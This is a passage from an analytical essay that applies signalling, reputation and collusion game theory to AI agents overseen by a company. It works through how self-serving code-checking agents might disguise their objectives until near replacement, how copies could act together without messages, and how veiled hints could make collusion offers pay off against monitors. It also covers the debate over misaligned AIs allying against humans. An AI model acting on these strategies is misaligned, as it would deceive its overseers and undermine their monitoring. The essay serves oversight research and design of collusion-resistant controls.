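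Partial pooling can also arise because checking takes effort. Wolitzky's MIT lecture notes, *Signaling Games* (2024), describe a result by the economist Tommaso Denti for a game in which the receiver must make an effort to observe the sender. If everyone behaved well, the receiver would stop observing, and the impostors would then misbehave. So impostors have to misbehave just often enough to make observing worthwhile. As observing takes less effort, they misbehave less often, and in the limit they never do. Making AI agents easier to monitor could therefore improve their behaviour while revealing less about their objectives.

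### Beliefs after an unexpected action

*Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994) points out that many equilibria survive only because the receiver would assume the worst about anyone who did something unexpected, a belief that Bayes' rule allows. *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (Cho and Kreps, 1987) proposed restrictions on such beliefs, the best known of which is the intuitive criterion.

The test applies to an equilibrium in which type t gets a payoff of u*(t) and nobody sends the signal s. It rules out as a sender of s every type that would get less than u*(t) from sending it, even with the receiver's most favourable reasonable response. The receiver should then believe that s comes from one of the remaining types. The equilibrium fails the test if, given that belief, some remaining type would be sure to get more than u*(t) by sending s.

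The pooling equilibrium in the earlier example of costly signals fails this test. In that example, full trust was worth 6, each unit of the signal reduced a faithful agent's payoff by 1 and a self-serving agent's by 2, and each agent got 4.8 if nobody signalled. Suppose nobody signals because B would take any signal as a sign of self-interest. A self-serving agent that sent one unit would get at most 6 − 2 = 4, which is less than the 4.8 it gets by not signalling. Only a faithful agent could gain from sending the unit, so B should trust the sender fully. A faithful agent would then get 6 − 1 = 5 and would send the unit, which breaks the equilibrium.

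Cho and Kreps showed that, with two types, the only equilibrium left in such a game is the separating one with the smallest sufficient signal, here 3 units. Faithful agents then get 3 and self-serving agents get 0, so both types do worse than in the equilibrium that the criterion removed. Kreps and Sobel also report the objection that this reasoning takes the payoffs of a suspect equilibrium for granted. Once B expects faithful agents to send one unit, silence reveals self-interest, and a silent agent no longer gets 4.8. A self-serving agent would then want to send the unit too, so it is wrong to infer that only a faithful agent would send it.

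The criterion does not rule out the disguise that matters most here, in which both types flag every error. If faithful agents never miss an error, the unexpected action is to accept one. Only a self-serving agent could gain from doing that, so B is right to be suspicious, and the equilibrium stands. The standard textbook example, which Wolitzky also uses, works the same way. A bully sees what people have for breakfast and wants to fight only the weak. Strong people prefer beer and weak people prefer quiche, but both care more about avoiding a fight. The criterion rules out the equilibrium in which everyone eats quiche but not the one in which everyone drinks beer.

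### Reputation when the type is unknown

With many periods instead of two, a small doubt about an agent's type can lead the agent to hide its type for a long time. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed this for a monopolist facing a series of potential competitors, each of which decides whether to enter its market. A competitor gets 0 if it stays out, b if it enters and the monopolist gives way, and b − 1 if it enters and the monopolist fights, where b lies between 0 and 1. A weak monopolist gets 0 from giving way, −1 from fighting and more than 1 if the competitor stays out.

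If everyone knows the monopolist is weak, it cannot build a reputation for toughness. It has no reason to fight the last competitor, since no one is left to deter. The last competitor will therefore enter no matter what happened earlier, so fighting the second-to-last is pointless too, and so on back to the first. The economist Reinhard Selten called this the chain-store paradox, because it seems obvious that a real chain store would fight early on.

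Kreps and Wilson added a small probability that the monopolist is strong, meaning that it prefers fighting to giving way, so a weak monopolist can now imitate a strong one. With b at ½ and a 10% chance that the monopolist is strong, all competitors stay out until three are left. The third from last enters, and a weak monopolist fights it with probability 1/3. If the monopolist fights, competitors raise their estimate of the chance that it is strong from 10% to 25%, and another fight against the next competitor would raise it to 50%. A weak monopolist always gives way to the last competitor. When more than ten competitors remain, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the monopolist is strong is enough to keep the next one out.

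Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result for a firm that would rather share any single market than fight over it. Competitors only need to assign a small probability to the firm following a fixed rule, such as always fighting. Milgrom and Roberts describe a reputation as others' beliefs about a player's unknown characteristics, which those others use to predict its behaviour. A reputation is worth more when the player has more occasions left to use it and when the player cares more about the future, just as a higher D or d makes A more willing to wait.

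This suggests that a self-serving code checker with a long job ahead of it will behave faithfully for most of that job, even if the company thinks faithful checkers are rare. The company gets good work during that time but learns almost nothing about the checker. The danger comes near the end, for instance when the checker expects a newer model to replace it soon.

A disguise can be worth keeping even when it fools nobody. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that competitors who all know the monopolist is weak may still stay out of the market, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. The monopolist then has a reason to keep fighting entrants to deter the others, and each competitor expects it to do so.

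Kreps and Wilson also analysed a monopolist and a single repeat competitor, each unsure of the other's type. A weak player on either side pretends to be tough and gives in with only a small probability each time, hoping that the other will give in first. If both are weak, they may both keep up the pretence for a long while and lose money.

### Delegating to an AI that may be pretending

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) applies these ideas to people who take advice from an AI of unknown type. In the paper, a decision-maker such as a hospital chooses which patients should get a risky treatment. It gains 1 for each patient it treats who needs the treatment, loses 1 for each patient it treats who doesn't, and gets 0 for each patient it doesn't treat. The hospital knows what share of its patients need treatment, but not how further attributes, such as diet, relate to that need. It chooses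 which attributes to show the AI, and the AI reports the relationship. The hospital then treats every group in which, according to the report, at least half the patients need treatment.

An aligned AI reports the truth, while a misaligned one tries to do as much harm as possible but must keep its report consistent with what the hospital already knows to avoid detection. Suppose the hospital knows that 40% of patients need treatment, and it shows the AI an attribute that splits them into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients in need, and an aligned AI reports this, for a payoff of 0.4. A misaligned AI could instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the hospital's records. The hospital then treats the larger group, none of whom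 need it, for a payoff of −0.6. Without the AI, it would have treated nobody, for a payoff of 0.

The hospital can limit the damage by showing the AI only an attribute that singles out a small group, here just under 20% of patients. The AI cannot get the remaining patients treated, because half of them would have to need treatment, and that would exceed the known total. The payoff then ranges from about −0.2 to 0.2. Let α be the probability that the AI is misaligned, and assume that an aligned AI produces the best case and a misaligned one the worst. The expected payoff is then 0.4 − α for the broad attribute and 0.2 − 0.4α for the narrow one. The hospital should use the broad attribute if α is below 1/3, the narrow one if α is between 1/3 and 1/2, and neither if α is above 1/2. If fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients need treatment, there is no middle option, and the hospital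 switches from full access to none at α = 1/2.

Fudenberg and Liang make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the misaligned AI's goals are the exact opposite of the hospital's. A self-serving agent would usually do less harm, because it pursues rewards rather than damage. Their model also covers only one decision, so the AI has no later decisions to protect, and its only reason to hold back is to keep its report consistent with the data.

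*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user and an agent over two periods. In each period, the user either does a task alone, which always succeeds but takes effort, or pays a smaller fee to delegate it to the agent, which may fail. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic one wants to collect fees. The user doesn't know how honest or able the agent is, and sees how it performs only after delegating.

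The main result for the Confidence Game is that a strategic agent never imitates an honest one perfectly. If it did, every report of high confidence would be true, and the user would attribute any failure to bad luck. The agent would then bluff on a hard task, because doing so wouldn't harm its reputation. This differs from the two-period model above, where the company removed any agent it caught. In the Confidence Game, a failure hurts the agent only through what the user infers from it.

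How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on its reputation. Suppose a user delegates only after a report of high confidence, and trusts the agent enough to do so even if all strategic agents bluff. If the user would still trust the agent that much after a failure, a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task. If the user would do so only after a success, the agent weighs today's fee against the chance of failing and losing the next one. With weight δ on today's fee, 1 − δ on the next and a probability ρ of succeeding at a hard task, it bluffs every time if δ > (1 − ρ)(1 − δ). This is the earlier condition for revealing itself, with failure in place of getting caught. If the inequality is reversed, the agent bluffs only some of the time, and more often the more the user trusts it. Claiming low confidence on an easy task can also benefit the agent, but only if the user thinks that most agents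 are strategic.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and gave it its true chance of success on each task. Across 100 combinations of beliefs and weights, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones. Where the theory predicts bluffing every time, it bluffed on 72% of hard tasks. The model seems to have been too cautious about its reputation. On average, it estimated a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a confident report in situations where the user was certain to.

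In another test, the model had to estimate its own chances of answering real mathematics questions correctly. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points when the researchers asked it directly and by 19 points in the game. The game supplied the incentive in both experiments, so they measure how a model responds to such an incentive, not how often models already have the objective.

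The researchers also calculated that a user who took the reports in the first experiment at face value would lose 68% of the gains that an honest agent would have brought. Of that loss, 71% came from information that the reports no longer contained, so even a user who knew exactly how the agent bluffed could not have recovered that part.

### Hidden from the company and from each other

Pooling hides a self-serving agent from anyone who can observe only its behaviour, including other self-serving agents. Suppose A and B are both self-serving, their types are independent, and both flag every error to avoid removal. They would earn more by accepting each other's errors, but neither knows that the other is willing. B flags everything, as a faithful agent would, so A's estimate of the probability that B is self-serving stays at 20% however long they work together. To learn more, one of them would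 have to do something a faithful agent wouldn't, in front of an agent it believes is probably faithful.

The disguise that protects each agent from the company therefore also makes it harder for the agents to collude. This is an advantage of strict audits of small matters, although they also prolong the disguise. If audits are too weak to make the agents pool, the agents can find each other quickly. With the flagging rates of 90% and 30% used at the start, two accepted errors raised the suspicion from 20% to 92%.

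The argument is much weaker for copies. Pooling stops agents from learning about each other through behaviour, but they keep their prior beliefs, and a copy can base those on its own type. In the earlier example, a self-serving A put the chance that its copy B was also self-serving at 75% before seeing B do anything, and B's perfect record does not lower that figure. The company still puts the chance at 20% for each agent, so pooling hides their objectives from the company but hardly from each other.

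This helps A only if A knows that B is a copy. If A thinks there is an even chance that B comes from an unrelated developer, its estimate drops to about 48%. The 75% is also only an assumption. If the copies' objectives come mostly from different users' instructions, their types could be close to independent, and the original argument would apply again.

A company that knows it is running copies can make the same inference, and might remove both when it catches one. Each copy then benefits if the other stays disguised. Suppose the expected loss from acting today is 1.8, as before, and the company catches each offender independently. If A expects a self-serving B to act today, there is a 0.75 × 0.2 = 15% chance that B will get them both removed anyway. A's expected loss from acting then falls to 0.85 × 1.8 = 1.53, because it has less to protect. If acting would gain A 1.6, it acts only if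 it expects B to act too. Self-serving copies could therefore stay disguised for a long time and then start acting at the same time, without exchanging a message.

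## When is it worth proposing collusion to an agent whose objective is unknown?

If self-serving agents all behave like faithful ones, they cannot identify each other by observation. One of them has to propose collusion, which exposes the proposer, because a faithful agent would not make such an offer in earnest.

### The threshold for an offer

Suppose A is self-serving and considers proposing to B that they accept all of each other's errors. In the running example, this earns each agent 0.4 points a round more than honest checking. If A expects another 15 rounds and values them all equally, it gains 6 if B is willing. If B is faithful, B reports the offer and the company fines A 4 points. With p as the probability that B is willing, the offer pays if

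6p ≥ 4(1 − p), which gives p ≥ 0.4.

With a fine of 14 points, p must be at least 0.7. For any gain G and loss L, the threshold is L / (G + L). If the company removes A instead of fining it, A loses the 0.6 points a round it would have earned honestly. That comes to 9 points over 15 rounds, so the threshold falls to 0.6.

At the 20% prior used so far, A should keep quiet, since even with the smaller fine the offer has an expected payoff of 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 4 = −2. If A knows that B is a copy, it assigns 75%, which is above all three thresholds. If B is equally likely to come from an unrelated developer, A assigns 48%, and the offer has a positive expected payoff only when the fine is 4.

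These figures assume that every self-serving agent would accept, which probably overstates how many would. A self-serving B might prefer a reward for reporting the offer, or suspect that the company sent it as a test. If B would gain 6 by accepting a real offer and lose 14 by accepting a fake one, it should accept only if it thinks at least 70% of offers are real. Real offers are rare when self-serving agents are cautious, so it might take only a few fake ones to make B refuse. If half of all self-serving copies would report the offer, A's 75% chance of acceptance falls to about 38%, and the offer isn't worth making even at a fine of 4.

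An agent that turns A down without reporting it does A no harm. The exact condition therefore compares acceptances with reports:

P(accept) × G ≥ P(report) × L.

### Several partners and correlated types

Some plans need more than one partner. Suppose five other agents review every piece of code, any of them can block it, and A's gain and fine are again 6 and 4. If each of the five is willing with a probability of 0.8 and their types are independent, all five are willing with a probability of 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. That is below the break-even probability of 0.4, so the offer is not worth making, although it would be worth making to any one of them alone. If the five are perfectly correlated copies, either all of them are willing or none are, so the joint probability stays at 0.8 and the offer is worth making even if the fine is 14.

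Real agents probably fall in between. Suppose that, with probability c, a single draw determines the type of all five (perhaps because the same flaw in training affected them all), and that otherwise their types are independent. The joint chance is 0.33 + 0.47c, which reaches 0.4 when c is about 15% but 0.7 only when c is about 79%. So a modest suspicion that the five share a flaw is enough for A to make the offer when the fine is small, but A has to be fairly sure of it when the fine is large.

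For the company, adding more reviewers of the same model may therefore do little to deter collusion. If the five reviewers' types are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one would refuse, compared with 20% if they are perfect copies. Independence helps less when a single reviewer can't stop the plan. If any four of the five could carry it out and the fifth couldn't prevent it, there would be enough willing reviewers 74% of the time with independent types, almost as often as with copies.

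### Why people make such offers indirectly

People face the same problem when they offer bribes. Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, modelled a driver who has run a red light and doesn't know whether the officer who stopped him is honest or corrupt. The driver loses c₀ if he pays a bribe, c₁ if he gets a ticket and c₂ if the officer arrests him for bribery, where c₀ < c₁ < c₂. If a share q of officers are honest, an open offer is better than silence when

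q < (c₁ − c₀) / (c₂ − c₀).

Suppose the bribe is $50, the ticket is $250 and an arrest is as bad as losing $1,050. Compared with accepting the ticket, openly offering a bribe saves the driver $200 if the officer is corrupt and leaves him $800 worse off if the officer is honest. He should therefore make the offer only if fewer than 200 / (200 + 800) = 20% of officers are honest, which is the same threshold that A faced.

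The driver's third option is a veiled offer, such as wondering aloud whether they could settle the matter on the spot. A corrupt officer may take the hint, while an honest one who understands it may still lack the proof for an arrest and just write the ticket. If half of all officers are honest, silence costs the driver $250, while an open offer costs $550 on average and a hint that works this way costs $150 on average.

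Pinker and colleagues show that hinting is the driver's best option only if honest officers need stronger evidence to make an arrest than corrupt officers need to accept a bribe. If both are equally likely to act on any given remark, a vaguer remark reduces the chance of a deal and the chance of an arrest by the same proportion, so the driver does best either by keeping quiet or by being completely explicit. Pinker and colleagues consider the difference in evidence plausible because innocent drivers sometimes make similar remarks, and an officer who arrests one of them may face a charge of false arrest. Corrupt officers also have reasons to be cautious, such as the risk of a sting operation.

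The same reasoning works for A. Suppose a willing B would act on a hint half the time, and a faithful B would report it only 10% of the time. At a prior of 20% and a fine of 4, the hint has an expected payoff of

0.2 × 0.5 × 6 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.28,

compared with −2 for the open offer. Indirectness can therefore make an offer worthwhile far below the 40% threshold. The company can remove this advantage by getting faithful agents to report more of what looks suspicious. In this example, the hint stops paying once they report 19% of hints. More of their reports will then concern innocent remarks, but a company does not need a court's standard of proof to look into something, so its agents have less reason to hold back than a police officer does.

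Pinker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to everyday requests, such as offering a head waiter money for a quick table, where the penalty for being refused is emotional. *Rationales for indirect speech* (Lee and Pinker, 2010) likewise argues that speakers hint because they don't know whether the listener will cooperate. *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals*, a later study of how people interpret indirect remarks, credits Lee and Pinker with evidence for plausible deniability, based on people's judgments of what speakers intend. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) found that some language models with a hidden shared role recognised each other more often than chance, and that monitors often missed it.

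People also hint when the hint fools nobody. Pinker and colleagues explain this with common knowledge, which two people have when both know something, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. If Harry invites Sally up to see his etchings and she declines, both know what he meant. But Sally may think Harry considers her naive, and Harry may think Sally considers him dense, so they can carry on as friends. If he had asked her outright, neither could have pretended to misunderstand.

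The lack of common knowledge is also a drawback for agents that want to collude. Two agents that have only exchanged hints may each believe that the other is willing but still doubt that it will follow through.

### When messages cannot remove the doubt

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed how much damage such doubts can do. The following version adapts the game to the two code checkers. Each knows that the other is self-serving, but collusion is safe only when the company's audit is off. The audit is off half the time, and only A can see whether it is. Whenever it is off, A's computer automatically sends a message to B's. B's computer confirms it, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. Each agent sees only how many messages its own computer has sent. If both collude while the audit is off, each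 gains 6. An agent that colludes alone or while the audit is on loses 14, and an agent that refuses gets 0.

If B has received nothing, the audit is almost certainly on, so B refuses. If A has seen that the audit is off but has received no confirmation, either its message or B's confirmation got lost. It is slightly more likely (50.25%) that the message got lost, because a confirmation can get lost only if the message arrived. If the message got lost, B will refuse. The chance that B colludes is therefore at most 49.75%, and A needs 70%, so A refuses too. If B has received one message but no answer to its confirmation, it faces the same odds about A and refuses as well. The same argument applies after every further message, so the agents never collude, even after a hundred confirmations. By then each knows that the audit is off and that the other knows it, but the chain of "A knows that B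 knows that A knows" is still finite.

The result depends on the penalty for colluding alone and on the endless confirmations. If an agent that colludes alone loses only 4, it needs a 40% chance that the other will join in, so 49.75% is enough. There is then an equilibrium in which A colludes whenever the audit is off and B colludes whenever it has received a message. If A's computer sent one message and B's could not reply, A would be 99% sure that the message had arrived, and the two could collude even if the penalty were 14. Confirmations make collusion harder because A has to interpret a missing one.

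Morris (2000) found in *Faulty Communication* that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic message timing and in some settings with more than two players. It may also hold when players choose whether to send a message. Still, a company should not rely on it as a safeguard. People rarely follow such an induction through to the end, and language models, which learn largely from human text, may not either.

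### When everyone is slightly unsure of the situation

Small doubts can prevent joint action even when players exchange no messages that could get lost. Carlsson and van Damme showed this in 1993 using global games, in which each player observes the true situation with a small error of its own.

*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) gives an example in which two players each decide whether to invest. A player that invests gets θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if not, and a player that doesn't invest gets 0. If both know θ exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria in which the players don't randomise, one where both invest and one where neither does. If each player instead observes θ with a small independent error, the only strategy that survives is to invest when the observed value is above ½.

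The doubt starts with extreme observations. A player that observes a value below 0 will not invest whatever the other does. A player that observes a value slightly above 0 therefore has to consider that the other may have seen one below 0 and will refuse. It has little to gain and much to lose, so it refuses too. That makes slightly higher values unattractive as well, and the reasoning continues up to ½. Likewise, players invest at values above 1, then slightly below 1, and so on down to ½. At ½, a player thinks the other is equally likely to have seen a higher or a lower value, so the expected payoff from investing is θ − ½ = 0. The cut-off is the same however small the errors are.

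Morris and Shin applied the idea in 1998 to currency attacks, in which many speculators have to sell a currency together to force a devaluation (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides). *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2004) sets out the simplest version with many players. Each player decides whether to join an attack. Joining costs c, and those who join receive a prize of 1 if at least a share θ of players join. Each player observes θ with a small independent error.

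The outcome depends on a player that is just undecided about joining. Its observation says nothing about how it ranks among the others, so, as Morris and Shin show, it should regard every share of participants from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The chance that at least a share θ will join is then 1 − θ, so joining is worthwhile if

1 − θ ≥ c, or θ ≤ 1 − c.

If joining costs 0.7 of the prize, the attack takes place only when 30% participation would be enough for it to succeed. When half the players are needed (θ = 0.5), none of them joins, even though each would gain 0.3 of the prize if they all did.

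Plans that need everyone to join do especially badly. If A needs all five of the other reviewers, and each has a slightly different impression of how risky the plan is, an undecided A should regard every number of partners from zero to five as equally likely. The chance that all five join is then one in six, far below the 40% A needs, even if A knows that all five are self-serving.

Morris and Shin discuss when players can solve this problem by talking. If a player that stays out is no better off when the other joins, the players can truthfully tell each other what they observed, and they join whenever it is good for both. But a player that wants the other to join even when it stays out itself has a reason to exaggerate, so the players will no longer be fully honest. The code checkers are in this second situation. A earns a point when B accepts its faulty code, whether or not A accepts B's,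 so A has a reason to tell B that collusion is safe even when A doesn't believe it.

A failed attempt also discourages the next one. In a multi-period version of the model, Angeletos and colleagues show that players learn from a failed attack that success requires more participation than they had hoped. No further attack can follow until players receive enough new private information. After that, there may be several equilibria, some with new attacks and some without.

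The single cut-off depends on the players' errors being independent and on their private information being precise compared with what they all know in common. Copies of one model that read the same logs may make the same errors, so each copy can be fairly sure that the others see what it sees. The equilibrium in which all of them join then becomes possible again. Copies therefore have two advantages as colluders. They can infer one another's types from their own, and they are less likely to disagree about when to act.

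### Would AIs with different goals ally against humans?

These models bear on a dispute about future AIs that are more capable than people. Some researchers hope to control such systems by having them watch each other. If the AIs do not share human goals, they probably do not share one another's either, so each might have a reason to expose the others. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this would fail. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most of what people can do.)

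The post first presents two established arguments. One is that very capable AIs will reason alike because some ways of reasoning are better than others. Each could then predict the others' decisions by examining its own thinking, and would know that if it chose to conspire and share the gains honestly, the others would too. Humans reason differently and would be left out. The other argument is that AIs would learn to read and specify their own goals exactly. They could then build a successor that pursues a weighted combination of those goals, and each could verify that the successor was fair to it. Humans could not take part in the deal because they would be unable to verify an AI's goals.

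The author finds both arguments plausible but thinks a simpler one is enough. Powerful parties that dislike each other often still cooperate to exploit weaker ones, because they can negotiate with each other faster and more often than with the weak. In the post's hypothetical example, a tribe tries to play two colonial powers off against each other by offering to help one in return for protection. But the two powers meet much more often with each other than with the tribe, so the rival learns of the plot and makes a counter-offer the tribe can't match.

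Commenters on the post raised several objections:

- One argues that some of the AIs would be at least partly aligned with humans and would form a natural coalition around them. The others might unite in response, much as the Axis powers did against the Allies in the Second World War.
- The same commenter disputes the colonial analogy. European powers mostly fought each other for territory, and local peoples often allied with one side. The post's author asks how often those peoples ended up better off, and the commenter replies that outcomes varied a lot, with the Cherokee faring much better than the Pequot.
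- Another commenter objects that most software handles one request at a time and then forgets it. An AI that runs in this way would not know who sent a request or whether anyone was watching, and would have no time to spare for bargaining.

Designers could do what the last objection describes, but they usually don't now. Many of today's agents work for hours and keep notes, and the agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident found a way to communicate.

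The researcher Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that collusion among capable AIs is fragile if designers take care to make it so. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument, which goes back to a report for the Future of Humanity Institute. It mainly concerns question-answering systems, some of which would check the answers of others. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, interact repeatedly and can succeed even if some of them refuse. Designers can reverse each of these conditions by using many systems with different training, knowledge and roles, setting some to audit or compete with others, and restricting communication between them. They can also rerun a system from a saved state to see how it behaves under different circumstances. Drexler accepts that copies of a system may support each other's deceptions and would treat several copies as a single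 source of information.

Critics replied that if twenty systems much smarter than their designers could all do better by cooperating, it would be naive to assume they wouldn't find a way. They would not need similar goals, since two AIs that want quite different things may both prefer half of the world's resources to none. Drexler answered that "smart entities will cooperate" is too vague a reason to dismiss a whole approach. Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so examples of arrangements that fail to prevent it don't refute this claim.

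To meet the threshold, each AI must be confident that enough of the others would join the alliance. The LessWrong post bases this confidence on correlated reasoning, but two AIs that reason equally well will still choose differently if one of them wants humans to stay in control. The argument therefore also assumes that no AI able to wreck the plan is on the humans' side, which the first commenter denies. The AIs must also trust one another to divide the gains as agreed once humans can no longer interfere. Correlated reasoning could justify that trust only under a disputed decision theory, and building a successor together could justify it only if the AIs could verify the successor's goals.

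Drexler's case requires each AI to think that there is a fair chance of a refusal, a single refusal to be enough to ruin the plan, and the chances of refusal to be fairly independent. It does not require any particular AI to be faithful. AIs with different roles and knowledge could still share a flaw in their objectives if they were trained on similar text by similar methods, so their chances of refusing may not be independent. In the example of five partners, the offer became worthwhile at a 15% chance of such a shared flaw when the fine was small, and at 79% when it was large. Diversity is therefore a much more reliable protection when the penalty for a failed offer is severe. Doubts about the situation also support Drexler's case, since in the electronic mail game and in global games agents may fail to act together even when all are willing.

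Drexler's claim seems easier to defend than the post's, because it requires only one arrangement to work, while the post's requires all of them to fail. But the designers would also have to know that their arrangement works. If self-serving systems pool, a group of five with the same hidden objective and a group of five with unrelated objectives may both have perfect records, and the designers will not be able to tell from behaviour alone which group they have.

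## Can agents with private information keep a price or bidding agreement?

Private information makes it hard for bidders and sellers to carry out an agreement to collude. Colluding bidders do best if the one who values the item most wins it at a low price, and colluding sellers do best if the one with the lowest cost makes the sale at a high price. But each agent knows only its own value or cost, and may misreport it to get a bigger share. A member may also leave if it would earn more by competing, or undercut the others when they are unlikely to notice. In this section, an agent's type is mostly its value or cost, although some of the experiments with AI agents also vary their objectives.

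### A bidding ring with two members

A bidding ring is a group of bidders who agree not to compete with one another. *Bidding rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) compares rings whose members can pay each other with rings whose members can't. Suppose agents A and B bid for one item in a sealed-bid auction, where the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each agent's value for the item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the other's. The seller sets no reserve price, so it accepts any bid, even 0.

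If the agents compete, each bids half its value. When B does this, a bid of b wins with probability 2b and gives A an expected profit of 2b(v − b), where v is A's value. This is highest at b = v/2. A then wins with probability v and makes v/2 when it wins, so its expected profit is v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all values.

If they form a ring without side payments, both can bid 0 and let the seller pick a winner at random. Each agent then expects a profit of v/2, which averages 1/4. But an agent with a value of 1 gains nothing from the ring. It expects 1/2 there, and in competition it would win for certain and keep the same amount.

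The ring would do better if the agents told each other their values and only the one with the higher value bid. Without side payments, however, both would claim a value of 1, because a higher claim improves an agent's chance of winning without reducing its profit if it wins. The ring could make high claims less attractive by having agents with values above ½ bid 1/3 and the others bid 0. An agent with a value of exactly ½ is then indifferent, since a ¾ chance of winning at a price of 1/3 is worth as much to it as a ¼ chance of winning for nothing. Each agent therefore has reason to follow the rule honestly, and the item goes to the agent with the higher value more often than if both always bid 0. Yet their average profit falls from 1/4 to 3/16, because the higher bids go to the seller. *Auctions and Bid Rigging* (Hendricks, McAfee and Williams, 2014) reports that McAfee and McMillan showed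 that, for a large class of value distributions, a ring without side payments can do no better than identical bids.

Side payments keep this money inside the ring. The members first hold an auction of their own, known as a knockout. The higher bidder in the knockout takes the item from the seller for 0 and pays its knockout bid to the other agent. In equilibrium each bids a third of its value. An agent with value v wins with probability v and keeps two-thirds of v, and otherwise it receives a third of the other's value. Its expected profit is

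(2/3)v² + (1 − v²)/6 = v²/2 + 1/6,

which is exactly 1/6 more than in competition, whatever its value. The average is 1/3, the most the two can get, because the item always goes to the agent that values it more and the seller receives nothing.

| Agent's value | Profit in competition | In a ring without side payments | In a ring with side payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| ½ | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
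| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Real knockouts do not always produce honest bids. Hendricks and colleagues describe a ring of stamp buyers in the United States in which losing members received larger payments if they had bid more in the knockout. Such rules give members a reason to bid more than the item is worth to them, so the ring may outbid an outsider who values the item more than any member does.

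### Staying in the ring and keeping to the agreed bid

An agent with a very high value has little reason to join a ring without side payments. If members face an expected fine of 0.02 and an agent that refuses to join faces ordinary competition, agents with values above 0.96 prefer to compete. So do agents with values below 0.04, which would rarely have made a profit anyway.

Side payments solve this problem in the example, but not when the item is worth the same to everyone and bidders differ only in their estimates of its value, as with an oil field. Hendricks and colleagues report that a bidder with a high estimate may stay out of the ring even if it is legal. Joining would save that bidder money in the seller's auction, but it would have to outbid the other members in the knockout, where they bid aggressively because they no longer fear winning an item that turns out to be worth less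 than they thought.

A bidder can also gain by staying outside the ring. In a sealed-bid auction, a ring bids less than its strongest member would have bid without it, so an outsider sometimes wins an item that it would otherwise have lost. In an ascending auction, the ring bids up to its strongest member's value, so outsiders gain nothing from it.

Members also have to keep to their agreed bids. If A and B have agreed that A will win at 0, B can bid 0.01 and take the item. McAfee and McMillan assumed that the ring could enforce its members' bids. Hendricks and colleagues cite a later result that a ring cannot improve on competition in this kind of auction if it can enforce only side payments and bases them only on reported values. Cheating is less tempting when the winner pays the second-highest bid. The chosen winner can then bid its full value, so another member could take the item only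 by paying more than it is worth to that member.

Repetition can replace outside enforcement if members care enough about future auctions. Thomas (2001), in *Collusion and Optimal Reserve Prices in Repeated Procurement Auctions*, analysed sellers that compete for a buyer's contracts, where the lowest price wins. With two sellers, costs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a highest acceptable price of 1, the average profits are again 1/6, 1/4 and 1/3. The most tempted member is a seller with a cost of 0 whose turn it is to lose. By undercutting the chosen winner slightly, it gains almost 1. If the sellers then compete forever, it loses 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12 in every later round. With d as the value of a gain next round relative to the same gain now, cheating does not pay if

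d/(1 − d) × 1/12 ≥ 1, which gives d ≥ 12/13, or about 0.92.

With side payments, the loss is 1/6 per round and the threshold falls to 6/7 (about 0.86). The two code checkers needed to value the next round only a third as much as the current one. Sellers with private costs need much more patience, because the agreement has to hold even when a member draws the cost that makes cheating most attractive.

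Thomas also found that adding sellers sometimes makes collusion easier. In this example, a third seller leaves both thresholds unchanged because each member's share of the collusive profit and the profit it would earn in competition shrink by the same amount. A buyer can raise the thresholds by refusing high prices.

### Price wars that nobody caused

The calculation so far assumes that the others always notice when a member cheats. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give a simple formula for the case when they may not. If cheating gains a member g now, the breakdown of the agreement takes L from it in every later round, and its partner notices with probability ρ, the member stays honest if

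d ≥ g / (g + ρL).

With the code checkers' gain of 0.2 and loss of 0.4, the threshold is 1/3 if the partner notices all cheating, 1/2 if it notices half and 2/3 if it notices a quarter. A member's temptation to cheat therefore depends on how much its partner can see, so the better-informed member has more reason to cheat.

In Keppo and colleagues' model, a partner may miss cheating but never suspects an honest member. In many real cartels, members can also wrongly suspect an honest partner. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011) point out that sellers of citric acid and of the feed additive lysine negotiated prices privately with industrial buyers, so neither prices nor sales were public. A firm whose sales fell could not easily tell whether a rival had undercut it or demand had dropped. In 1992 the lysine producers allocated 73,500 tons of sales to the largest firm and 6,000 tons to the smallest.

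Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed this problem in 1984. In a simplified version, two sellers each earn 1 a round at the agreed price. In one round out of ten, demand vanishes and neither sells anything. A seller that undercuts the other takes the whole market and earns 2. A seller that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand vanished or the other seller undercut it. Both sellers value a payoff 0.9 times as much if it comes one round later.

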